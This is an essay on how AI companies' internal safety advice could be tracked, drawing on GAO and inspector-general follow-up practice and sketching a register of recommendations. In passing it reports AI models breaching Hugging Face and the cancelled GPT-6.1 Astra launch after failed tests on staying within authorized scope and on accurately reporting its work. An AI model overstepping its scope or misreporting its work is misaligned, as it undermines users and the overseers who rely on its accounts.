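# Measuring whether internal AI safety recommendations change company decisions

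## Who gives safety advice inside AI companies and who decides

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to tell them when a model is too risky to keep training, use or sell. One company gives this job to a committee of senior staff and another to a single officer, and the research teams that test models for dangerous abilities often do some of it too. An internal safety function is any team, committee or officer inside an AI company whose job includes advising on safety or ethics. Its formal output is a recommendation, which is a recorded statement that a named decision-maker should or should not take a specific action.

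Outsiders rarely learn how often AI companies follow internal safety recommendations, and a board of directors may not know either. Finding out requires knowing who advises whom and what happens when they disagree, then keeping records of the recommendations and counting how many were followed. It is harder to determine whether the advice changed anything, since a company can follow advice to do what it had already planned.

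### What the advice covers

A good deal of safety work happens before a model is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts safety work by stage: research, internal deployment (the company's own use of a model) and external deployment. During training, advisers may have to consider whether to continue a run at all. Before internal deployment, they advise on whether staff can use the model, and under what monitoring. Before a release, they usually advise on which safeguards are enough. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, restricting access to vetted customers, or tightening security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy it.

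Some of the largest decisions of 2026 came early in model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold. OpenAI cited an incident in which its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that becomes routine, more safety advice will concern training decisions that customers don't see.

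### Advising, deciding and blocking

An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker can reject. The decision-maker makes the decision and is accountable for the result. Someone with a veto can stop a release but cannot order one. People tend to blur these powers when they say that a safety team "signed off" on a model, which could mean that the team gave an opinion, made the decision or declined to use a veto.

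Whether a safety committee can block releases or only advise determines what a count of its accepted recommendations can show. If it can block releases, the company respects 100 percent of its objections because it can't release a model over them. How often the committee objects would be a more useful measure. If the committee only advises, executives may act on anywhere from none to all of its recommendations, so the share they act on gives some information about how the company treats its advisers.

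A company can also grant different powers over different decisions. OpenAI has a system that monitors its training and evaluation runs and pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives safety staff a narrow power to block, which they share with the researchers. OpenAI's published rules don't give its safety committee the power to block releases.

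### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that passes the "High" threshold, and also during development if the model passes the "Critical" one.

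Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for deeper work first, such as trials with human experts. If the model has crossed one, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which describes how harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. SAG can then recommend deployment or ask for more evidence about the safeguards. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or a release on different terms.

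SAG's recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy and whether to accept the remaining risk. It can reject SAG's advice or decide without SAG's participation. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so SAG cannot delay a launch by withholding its view. Leadership also appoints SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group.

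SAG does decide a few things itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm, and makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Coverage decisions affect any count of recommendations, because SAG may never make one about a model outside the framework. OpenAI also commits SAG to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible, but it will tend to lead SAG to ask for things that executives can readily grant, and a high rate of agreement would partly reflect that tendency.

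The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors sits above the executives. Under Appendix B, the committee has visibility into the process, can review decisions and can require reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published seven months before Appendix B, states that the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Appendix B does not mention delay, although a board that can reverse a decision to release a model can presumably postpone the release. The 2024 wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a release without the other directors.

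These arrangements may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also disputes a *Financial Times* report that it disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) followed up on that report. The existing framework was still in use on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

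### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has given its safety officer more power. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff who had tested a model wrote up their findings for the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, so on paper the officer had something close to a power to block a release, which SAG lacks. Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

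Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could go on general release only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google named three councils that might review its plans for such models but did not specify which would act in a given case. On that description, the people who write the safety case give the advice, and the council decides, or can at least block the release. Both companies have since revised their documents, so these versions show the kind of arrangement each has favoured but not necessarily the current rules.

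A count of "recommendations followed" would therefore mean different things at the three companies. At OpenAI, it would compare the Safety Advisory Group's view with the chief executive's. At Anthropic, the safety officer was one of the two people deciding under the 2024 rules, so the comparison would have to start with the views of the staff who wrote the report. At Google DeepMind, it would have to start with what staff proposed to the council.

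### The figure nobody publishes

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public account of how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It supplements the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when announcing the new document. The new document refers readers back to Appendix B for who decides about deployment.

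Under the section on mitigations, when OpenAI judges a model's remaining risk acceptable, it writes down a justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Recommendations from SAG and outside experts inform this document "as available and appropriate". "Inform" is loose enough to cover an executive who considers a recommendation to delay and releases the model anyway. OpenAI does not promise to publish SAG's recommendations or to report how often leadership follows them.

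The Preparedness Framework has the same gap. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. These disclosures show why the company thought a model was safe to release, but not whether its own advisers agreed. Internally, OpenAI documents the reports that SAG receives and SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material, but they aren't entitled to learn how leadership responded. Still, someone with access to both SAG's files and the record of launch decisions could compare them. A company that keeps such records could calculate the figure with modest effort, so the figure isn't public mostly because companies choose not to publish it.

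No other large AI company appears to publish a count of what happened to its safety advice either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the companies' policies and lists accountability as a shared element. METR uses the term to mean that a company intends to set up internal and external oversight so that it carries out its own policy, which falls short of counting what happened to the advice. The closest thing to a published count covers outside experts' suggestions about one OpenAI model, gpt-oss.

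In September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for how it reported its work to users. Safety advice may have prevailed here, but the public account does not identify who recommended the cancellation or who decided on it. SAG may have advised against release, and leadership may have agreed. SAG may instead have proposed a release with conditions, and leadership may have chosen to go further. SAG may also never have given a formal view, because straying from a task and misreporting work are not among the three areas of risk that the Preparedness Framework tracks. Each of these histories would lead to a different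 entry in a record of advice and response, but outsiders cannot tell from the outcome alone which one occurred.

### Accepted, implemented, influential

Suppose a company is about to launch a coding model. On 3 March its safety committee records a recommendation that the head of product not let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) until tests show that fine-tuning leaves its refusals intact. On 5 March the head of product agrees. The recommendation is now accepted, which means that management has agreed to act, whether or not it has done so yet. On 2 April the company starts selling the model with fine-tuning switched off, so the recommendation is now implemented. It would also count as implemented if the company had achieved the same purpose another way, for instance by testing each customer's fine-tuned version before allowing its use.

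Acceptance is the easiest of these stages to announce. When OpenAI published its board committee's recommendations in September 2024, it said that it was adopting them and was still "carefully evaluating" a related idea, a center where AI companies could share information about security threats. The announcement showed that management had agreed to the recommendations, but it could not show which of them the company would carry out over the next year.

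Influence is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the recommendation. In the coding model example, the February product plan might already have put off fine-tuning until the summer because the servers were not ready. The company would then have implemented the committee's advice in full, but the advice would not have changed the launch. Alternatively, the head of product might have rejected the recommendation and launched with fine-tuning but, after reading the committee's reasoning, offered it only to fifty vetted customers. That launch would have been more cautious than it would have been without the advice. Under an uptake rate, the share of recommendations issued in a given period that the company implemented within a fixed time, the first case would count as a success and the second as a failure.

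Auditors of the US government have the longest experience of tracking what their advice leads to. These are the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the inspectors general, independent watchdogs inside the agencies who report to both the agency head and Congress. They resemble a body like SAG in that they can advise but not compel. The comparison is limited because they answer to a legislature and do much of their work in public, while SAG answers to the executives it advises. An agency head who ignores GAO may have to explain why at a congressional hearing, while a chief executive who overrules SAG has to explain the decision only if the board asks.

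## How GAO and inspectors general track their recommendations

GAO and the inspectors general (IGs) make thousands of recommendations a year. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*, updated in October 2026, reports more than 5,000 open GAO recommendations and more than 12,000 open IG recommendations. GAO and the IGs track them through deadlines, repeated status checks and reports to Congress. An AI company's safety committee would probably have dozens of open recommendations instead of thousands, but it would face the same problem of recommendations that are neither rejected nor carried out.

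### From draft to closure at GAO

In early 2023, GAO checked how well 24 large agencies reported to Congress on recommendations they had not yet carried out. The reports were uneven, and some agencies said the rules were confusing. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the federal budget, had reminded agencies of the rules without explaining them. GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023) therefore recommended that OMB's director clarify the rules in OMB's annual budget guidance, including how much detail agencies should give. It also recommended that the director tell agencies to consider copying good practices from elsewhere in government, such as publishing the list of outstanding recommendations as a spreadsheet.

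GAO sent a draft to OMB and the agencies before publishing its report. Under 31 U.S.C. § 718, the final report must include an agency's written comments on the draft. GAO must also disclose and explain any significant change it made to a finding or recommendation because of those comments. OMB had no comments. The Department of Justice said that the good practices were only suggestions and that GAO's recommendations could expand what the law required. GAO summarized these points in the report and kept both recommendations.

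A company would benefit from copying the rule about disclosing changes to drafts. If an executive persuades a safety committee to soften a draft recommendation, a log that begins with the final version will show only agreement, with no rejected recommendation to count.

GAO published the report on 5 June 2023. Under section 720 of the same title of the U.S. Code, the head of an agency that receives a GAO recommendation must submit a written statement on the action "taken or planned" within 180 days of the report. The statement goes to GAO, to the main oversight committee in each house of Congress and to the committees responsible for the program. The appropriations committees, which control the agency's money, receive it with the first budget request after the 180 days. OMB's statement was due by 2 December 2023, but GAO's public entry for the two recommendations has no mention of it. The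 earliest dated response there is from February 2024, when OMB told GAO that it would consider both recommendations for future guidance.

That entry, which anyone can read online, gives the addressee, the full text of each recommendation, a status label and a short history. In July 2024, OMB issued budget guidance that clarified which recommendations agencies should report and what to include about each one. GAO marked the recommendation on guidance "Closed – Implemented" 13 months after making it. The recommendation on good practices is still "Open". OMB had pointed out that the law did not require those practices, and by April 2026 it had sent GAO no further update. In the entry, GAO restates why it still thinks the change would help.

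OMB never agreed or disagreed with either recommendation, but it carried out one and has apparently done nothing about the other. A register that recorded only acceptance would have the same blank entry for both. A company's register needs separate columns for the company's response and the status of the work, with dates for both.

GAO's staff have traditionally recorded more than the public labels reveal. GAO's *How to Get Action on Audit Recommendations* (1991), a guide for government auditors, describes the system in detail. The staff who had done an audit remained responsible for its recommendations and reviewed every open one at least twice a year. They used a form that listed the recommendation's purpose, its expected benefits and the latest action on it. The form offered six categories of status:

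- action not yet started
- action in process
- action completed
- recommendation no longer applicable
- action taken, but not fully responsive
- recommendation still valid, but the agency intends no action

For either of the last two, staff also had to decide whether to keep the recommendation open. A reader who saw only the word "open" therefore could not tell an agency halfway through the work from one that had refused to start. Staff also had to do some checking of their own before accepting an agency's account of what it had done.

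The 1991 guide reported that agencies usually acted on a recommendation within three years or not at all. After three years, GAO analyzed whether action was still realistic and what else might bring it about, such as supplying questions for a congressional hearing. GAO could close a recommendation because the agency had carried it out or achieved the same result another way, but also because circumstances had made it obsolete or every feasible way of getting action had failed. Anyone who counts closed recommendations as successes therefore includes ones GAO gave up on.

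### From management decision to final action

An inspector general (IG) works inside the agency it audits, so its position is closer than GAO's to that of an internal safety function. Under the IG system, the agency responds in two steps. It first makes a management decision, which is its formal answer to the audit, and then takes final action, which means completing whatever it decided to do.

Suppose an IG issues a report on 15 January 2026 recommending that a department cut off former contractors' access to a payments database. OMB's Circular A-50, a 1982 instruction to agencies on audit follow-up, allows at most six months to resolve a recommendation, so the department has until 15 July. If it disagrees, it must explain why in writing, including any legal basis. If it agrees, it should normally write a plan with dates. The circular sets no fixed deadline for the corrective action itself,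 which should proceed "as rapidly as possible".

Management can report final action once it has done what it decided to do, which may be less than the IG recommended. The department might decide to review contractors' access once a year and leave the accounts open in the meantime. It could then report final action once it had set up the review, even though former contractors could still get into the database. An AI company would be doing the same if it recorded a safety recommendation as finished because the product team had completed its own, weaker plan.

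An IG can object to management's decisions in a report to Congress every six months. According to GAO's 1991 guide, the law then required the IG to list significant earlier recommendations on which corrective action was incomplete. For each older audit that still had no management decision, the IG had to explain the delay and give a desired timetable for the decision. The IG also had to describe significant decisions that management had revised and any significant decision with which the IG disagreed. Congress has since changed the reporting rules, but according to the Congressional Research Service, IGs must still identify each significant recommendation that awaits corrective action.

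Under the 1991 rules, the IG's report to Congress covered management's decisions on audits. The agency head sent that report with a separate account of progress on final action, including audits on which management had made a decision but not finished the work after a year.

Inspectors general's reports can take months to become public. *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, sets out the current deadlines. The reporting periods end on 31 March and 30 September, and the IG must give the report to the agency head by 30 April or 31 October. The agency head, who may not edit it, has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to make it public. If the department in the example missed its July deadline, the lapse could first appear in the October report, which might not become public until 29 January 2027,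 more than a year after the audit. OpenAI announced Astra at the start of September 2026 and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so a safety committee on the IG timetable could still be waiting for a decision about one model when the company launched the next.

Circular A-50 also requires each agency to appoint a senior official to oversee follow-up and to keep accurate records until the corrective action is complete. The agency must have a way to settle major disagreements with its auditors within the six months, and it must periodically look for trends across recommendations. The performance appraisals of the officials concerned must reflect how well they resolve and implement audit recommendations. An AI company could apply that last rule to its heads of product and research, who often have more reason to care about a launch date than about an open safety recommendation.

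### Getting the attention of people at the top

Routine follow-up often fails, and auditors then have to decide which recommendations are worth escalating. In its guide, GAO advises them to take a stalled but important recommendation to progressively higher levels of agency management. GAO now writes to agency heads about the recommendations it considers most valuable.

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) is a letter dated 28 July from Orice Williams Brown, the acting head of GAO, to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Brown asked for Hegseth's personal attention to military readiness, weapons acquisition and financial management. The Department of Defense had 1,567 open recommendations, and GAO had given 53 of them priority status, which it reserves for those that could significantly improve government operations, for instance by saving large sums or eliminating fraud. GAO sent copies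 of the letter to the relevant congressional committees and posted it on its website.

GAO explains in a footnote how it arrived at 53. In June 2025, it had listed 79 priority recommendations for the department. The department then implemented 17, while GAO removed the priority status from 16 others and added seven new ones. The list shrank by 26, or about a third, but the department had implemented only about half of the 33 recommendations that came off it.

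GAO (2026) counted 39 priority recommendations at the Department of Homeland Security in both May 2025 and July 2026. In between, the department implemented five, and GAO closed two that were no longer valid and added seven. From the totals alone, a reader would conclude that Defense had dealt with a third of its list and Homeland Security with none. A board that receives a count of open safety recommendations needs the same breakdown of what entered the list, what left it and why. Sometimes there is little to break down, as at NASA, which had four priority recommendations and had implemented none since the previous August, according to a GAO letter quoted in NASA Watch (2026).

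GAO also reports to Congress on many agencies at once. In 1991, it sent the appropriations committees an annual report on all open recommendations, which it had begun publishing earlier in the year so that members could use it to prepare for budget hearings. Its 2026 reports were narrower. According to FEDmanager's *GAO* (2026), a news item for federal managers, one covered 610 open recommendations that could save roughly $100 billion. Another listed 277 open matters for Congress itself to consider, so GAO also tracks whether Congress, which it works for, takes its advice. A safety committee that makes recommendations to the board could likewise log them alongside its recommendations to others in the company.

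IGs have a faster way to report urgent problems to Congress, known as a seven-day letter. An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them to the agency head immediately. The agency head, who often has the most to lose from passing the report on, then has seven calendar days to send it, with any comments, to the relevant committees of Congress. GAO's guide suggests considering the letter when management has rejected an important recommendation or put it off for too long. It also warns IGs to use the letter sparingly so that Congress keeps paying attention.

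OpenAI's published rules let the board's safety committee require reports from management. They describe no equivalent of the inspectors general's seven-day letter, which would require the chief executive to forward an urgent warning from the Safety Advisory Group within a fixed time.

None of these steps compels an agency to act. In a footnote to the Defense letter, GAO says Congress can write a recommendation into law, hold hearings on an agency's progress or withhold funds. In 1991, Nevada had a narrower power to withhold money from an agency that failed to plan how it would carry out audit recommendations.

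### Making agencies report on themselves

Until 2019, the public record of unfinished recommendations came mostly from the auditors. The *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019), usually called the GAO-IG Act, requires agencies to publish their own lists every year with their budget requests. An agency must list each public GAO recommendation that has been "open" or "closed, unimplemented" for at least a year, so an item stays on the list even after GAO stops pursuing it. The agency must also list each public IG recommendation at least a year old on which it has not taken final action.

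If the agency has decided against a GAO recommendation on its list, it must justify the decision in detail. If it has decided to adopt an IG recommendation, or a GAO recommendation with clear budget implications, it must give a timeline. It must also explain any discrepancy between its list and those of GAO and the IG. The Act sets no penalty for failing to meet these requirements. It also gave agencies 180 days, instead of 60, to send Congress the statement they owe after each GAO report.

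Early compliance was poor. *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, by the nonprofit Project On Government Oversight, reviewed the budget documents of 19 major agencies for fiscal years 2020 to 2022. By 2022, four agencies met all the requirements, ten met some and five met none. The Department of Energy, one of the five, listed audits but not the individual recommendations in them.

Some of the most useful findings concerned disagreements between agencies' lists and their IGs' lists. In a 672-page report, the Department of Health and Human Services counted 454 open IG recommendations, while its IG counted 486 that had been open for more than a year. The department explained that the other 32 were addressed to particular states or grant recipients, but POGO judged this insufficient because the department had not listed them individually. The Social Security Administration handled the problem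 better. It identified two recommendations that it considered closed and its IG considered open, and printed both explanations. If a company's safety committee and its product managers each kept a list, a board would want to start with the items on which they disagreed.

GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023), which led to the OMB recommendations, examined 24 agencies' reporting for fiscal year 2024 and reached a more favorable result. All 24 listed their open recommendations, and all but four gave the status of each one. Of the twenty that did, sixteen also followed the submission process, which required publishing on time with the budget and sending copies to GAO and the IG.

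Agencies had probably improved, but GAO also applied an easier test. GAO could not tell whether an agency that mentioned no discrepancies had found none or had never looked, so it did not grade agencies on whether they explained discrepancies. POGO did, and recommended that agencies with no discrepancies say so. Of the five agencies that POGO had found to meet no requirement, GAO found that Defense, Labor and the Interior now included both elements it checked, while Energy and the Small Business Administration included them only in part.

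An agency could pass GAO's test while giving readers very little information. Some agencies reported only that a recommendation was "open" or "in progress", while others described the actions they had taken and planned. One agency's list included nothing issued after January 2021, while another's included recommendations issued through January 2023. GAO also found practices that reduced errors. For example, the IG of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent the commission a monthly list of open recommendations and due dates, which helped the two catch mistakes before either published its figures.

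### Firings, blocked funds and a website that went dark

This tracking assumes that someone independent is writing the recommendations and that people can read them. Since January 2025, the IG system has had trouble with both independence and public access.

President Donald Trump fired 16 IGs that month, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Statement on one-year anniversary of mass firings of inspectors general* (2026). By November, he had fired 19 and replaced acting IGs at five more agencies, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Some of the new IGs had close ties to the people they now oversee. Katz and Alms (2026) reported in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* that Cheryl Mason, the IG for the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been senior adviser to the department's secretary before Trump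 chose her to replace the IG he had fired.

Oversight.gov is the public register of IG recommendations. It belongs to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress created to support IG offices across the government. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* asked Congress for only $850,000 for the site, out of a total budget of $22.5 million that came mostly from the IG offices and training fees. But CIGIE can't spend its money until OMB releases it, a step known as apportionment.

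On 26 September 2025, the administration told CIGIE that it would not release funds for the fiscal year starting on 1 October. Most CIGIE-hosted IG websites were offline by the start of the workday on 1 October, as POGO's *The Administration’s Latest Attack on Oversight* described, and visitors found a notice giving "a lack of apportionment of funds" as the reason. Oversight.gov, which held more than 34,000 reports, also went offline, according to Government Executive (2025). Defense One (2025) found that the IG sites for the Departments of Justice, Education, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs were among those unavailable. At least 15 IG sites, which carried audits and whistleblower hotlines, went down.

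A government shutdown began on the same day, but it did not cause the outage. Nextgov reported that a lapse in appropriations would not have stopped CIGIE's work, because CIGIE draws on a revolving account that does not expire each year. In a letter to OMB's director, Republican senators Collins and Grassley noted that OMB had called the withholding a "policy decision" and asked for it to be reversed. In October, the White House accused IGs of having become "corrupt" and "partisan". In November, OMB released nearly $4.3 million to fund CIGIE until 30 January 2026, and Oversight.gov came back online. The Congressional Research Service described the site's recommendations page as active in October 2026.

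For about seven weeks, the outage left people outside government without the one place where they could look up recommendations from across the IG offices. It did not change the status of any recommendation. GAO's database did not depend on CIGIE, and GAO is part of the legislative branch.

The loss of staff may do more lasting damage to the register than the outage did. The Partnership for Public Service found that the average IG office in a Cabinet department had 19 percent fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, these offices issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, and the Department of Education's IG issued 66 percent fewer. These counts don't reflect the reports' length or importance, although the Partnership saw little sign that IGs had switched to fewer, larger audits. Fewer audits will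 tend to produce fewer recommendations. If that continues, the number of open recommendations could fall without agencies fixing anything, and readers could mistake the drop for progress.

The semiannual reports for the second half of fiscal year 2025 were also late, taking an average of 106 days to become public instead of the usual 53. Homeland Security's took nine months. The shutdown explains some of the delay, and most reporting times returned to normal in the next period. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an IG finished a report late or an agency head held on to it. A register could settle this by recording the dates on which each person received the document and passed it on.

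Congress may give OMB control of Oversight.gov. On 22 July 2026, a House committee approved H.R. 9725, a bill to abolish CIGIE a year after enactment and move some of its duties to OMB. Comer's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026) would have OMB's director run the site and decide how IGs publish their reports there. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), the bill's supporters argue that CIGIE has become a bureaucratic mess and that its Integrity Committee, which handles complaints against IGs, is biased. They have some grounds for concern about the Integrity Committee's work. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* (2026) notes that GAO found significant failures in how it handled complaints. Those failures are a reason to reform the complaints process, but they have little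 bearing on who should keep the public list of recommendations.

OMB writes the rules for audit follow-up and also receives recommendations itself, including the one on good practices that is still open. It has also taken the IGs' register offline by withholding money. Similarly, OpenAI's leadership both rules on the Safety Advisory Group's advice and appoints the group's members. If the company also kept the only register on its own systems, executives could restrict access to it. A second copy held by the board would protect against that, but not against executives appointing members who raise fewer objections or leaving the group too short of staff to investigate.

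## Deciding what counts as a recommendation and logging it

Before a company can measure how much of its safety advice it follows, it must decide what counts as advice. Suppose a safety committee approves a launch on three conditions, and the reviewers who briefed it had asked for six other things in their memos. The company meets two of the conditions and grants one of the reviewers' requests. If the log holds only the committee's approval, the company followed 100 percent of its advice. If the log lists the three conditions instead, the figure is 67 percent, and adding the reviewers' requests lowers it to 33 percent. Each figure is accurate under its own counting rule, so the company should choose the rule before it knows the results.

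### Which advice to include

The narrowest option is to log only formal advice. The Congressional Research Service describes a GAO or IG recommendation as a formal suggestion that follows careful study and aims to resolve an identified issue. An AI company that copied this definition would log only the recommendations its safety committee adopts. These are easy to find, and nobody can argue later about whether a remark in a meeting was a recommendation. But the log would omit any proposals the committee gave up in negotiations before adopting its advice.

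The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a wider record. Its rule on documenting significant decisions, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the file on each decision to contain the recommendations of the employees responsible for the matter, including supervisors. The file must also record significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Employees working on the matter may add memos giving their own views, so a reviewer who opposes a decision can put their objection on file even if every superior disagrees.

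An AI company has good reason to log its reviewers' memos too, although later tests will make some of their requests unnecessary. It could label each entry as staff or committee advice and calculate a separate rate for each. Comments in a launch review are harder to log because many are questions or general worries. For example, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in several documents that the AI behind a planned chatbot could degrade critical thinking and flood Facebook groups with disinformation, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a 2023 *New York Times* report reprinted by Communications Today. A warning like that describes a danger without asking a named person to act. Whoever keeps the register should ask the author what action they want and from whom.

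Each condition attached to an approval should have its own entry in the register. The approval itself should also have an entry but should not count toward the uptake rate. Executives who want to launch a product will nearly always follow advice to launch it, so counting approvals would raise the rate without showing how executives treat unwelcome advice.

### One entry for each action

One document can contain dozens of recommendations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of how federal agencies manage their use of AI, made 35 (Bennet, 2024, *GAO Calls on Agencies to Fully Implement Federal Requirements*). If GAO tracked that report as a single item, the item would stay open until the slowest agency had finished implementing its recommendations.

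One recommendation can ask for several things. The Congressional Research Service quotes one from September 2026 that asks the heads of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health to update their agreement on developing drug scheduling recommendations, which concern how strictly the law should control a drug. The new agreement should reflect current procedures and include a clause to ensure regular review. If the agencies updated the procedures but left out the clause, a single register entry could not clearly show that they had followed only part of the recommendation. A company can avoid this problem by making a separate entry for each action the addressee could take or refuse independently of the others.

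Counting by action lets an author split one request into five, and it gives five small fixes more weight than one decision to delay a launch. Each entry should therefore include the number of the document it came from, so that readers can also count by document.

### Who can create, edit and withdraw an entry

Anyone whose job includes reviewing models for safety should be able to create an entry without a manager's permission. Editing needs stricter rules. Under the FDA's rule, the author dates and signs each document, and nobody may alter or remove it once it is complete. An author who later changes their mind writes a new document. Staff who worked on the matter generally keep access to the file, so they can check that their memos are still there.

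A company can build the same rule into a database that lets people add entries but not delete them. The addressee could add a response but not edit the recommendation. Only the author could withdraw an entry, with a written reason, and the withdrawn entry would stay visible. A manager might still pressure the author to withdraw an awkward recommendation, so the company should report the number of withdrawals alongside its uptake rate.

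A register should also assign each entry to both a person and a post, so that someone inherits the entry after a reorganization. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, one of its ethics teams documented concerns that users might come to depend on the chatbot too much or mistake it for a human. Microsoft laid off the team in mid-March, as Communications Today recounts, although the company said that hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

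### Making advice specific enough to track

GAO's 1991 guide explains how to write a recommendation that people will act on, and most of its advice also makes the recommendation easier to track. The auditor should address the recommendation to someone with the responsibility and authority to act, and name the relevant role if that person has several. The recommendation should state the action and its objective as specifically as possible, but leave the details to managers. The guide warns against vague phrases such as "consideration should be given to". It also discourages recommending further study except in rare cases. AI safety staff would find that rule hard to follow, because they often have good reason to ask for more tests.

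A recommendation also has to follow from the facts and address the cause of the problem. In the guide's example, an agency's staff get around a policy because they can't reasonably meet its requirements. Telling them to comply would achieve little, so the auditor should recommend simplifying the policy. GAO (2014) divides the finding behind a recommendation into four parts: how things should be, how they are, why the two differ, and what harm results.

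GAO doesn't always follow its own guide. In the recommendation that OMB has left open, GAO asked only that agencies "consider adopting, as appropriate" the good practices. An agency could have complied by considering the practices and adopting none of them, though the wording may not be why the recommendation is still open.

Suppose a reviewer had written this about the coding model from the first section: "We have concerns about fine-tuning and think the team should consider waiting until safeguards are more robust." The comment isn't clearly addressed to anyone. The team could satisfy it by holding a meeting, and nobody could say when the safeguards had become robust enough.

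To improve it, the reviewer would start with the finding. The company's launch standard requires a model to refuse at least 475 of 500 dangerous test requests. The coding model refused 490, but only 305 after testers fine-tuned it on ordinary customer data. Fine-tuning had weakened its refusals, and the company's fine-tuning service does not retest models afterward. As a result, a customer could get the model's help in writing malware. Two recommendations follow:

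- The head of product should keep fine-tuning switched off for all customers until fine-tuned versions refuse at least 475 of the 500 test requests.
- By 30 June, the head of engineering should make the fine-tuning service retest each customer's version and block any that refuses fewer than 475.

The first recommendation prevents harm at launch, and the second deals with the missing retest. They need separate entries because they go to different recipients and the company could carry out either one without the other.

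### A sample entry

The register entry for the first recommendation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 14, from launch review memo 7 |
| Date and time | 3 March, 10:42, from the system clock |
| Author | Lead safety reviewer for the coding model; the safety committee adopted the advice the same day |
| Addressee | Head of product |
| Action | Keep fine-tuning switched off for all customers until fine-tuned versions refuse at least 475 of the 500 test requests |
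| Purpose | Prevent customers from weakening the model's refusals |
| Evidence | Test report of 27 February: 490 refusals before fine-tuning, 305 after |
| Severity | High, in the author's judgment |
| Deadline | Response by 10 March; action in place by 2 April |
| Decision it bears on | Which features to include in the launch on 2 April |
| Management's plan before the advice | Product plan of 20 February: fine-tuning available to all customers at launch |

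Some of these fields come from GAO's 1991 form. Recording a recommendation's purpose helps if the head of product later proposes a different solution, because the reviewer can judge whether it would achieve the same thing. GAO's form also had a field for a recommendation's financial value, in bands such as "over $100 million". An AI company would instead need a severity scale based on harm, and might reserve the top rating for advice that, if ignored, could contribute to the severe harms its safety policy covers.

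The response deadline should depend on the decision, and it has to leave time to change the plan. Advice to leave out a feature does little good if the head of product reads it after the launch.

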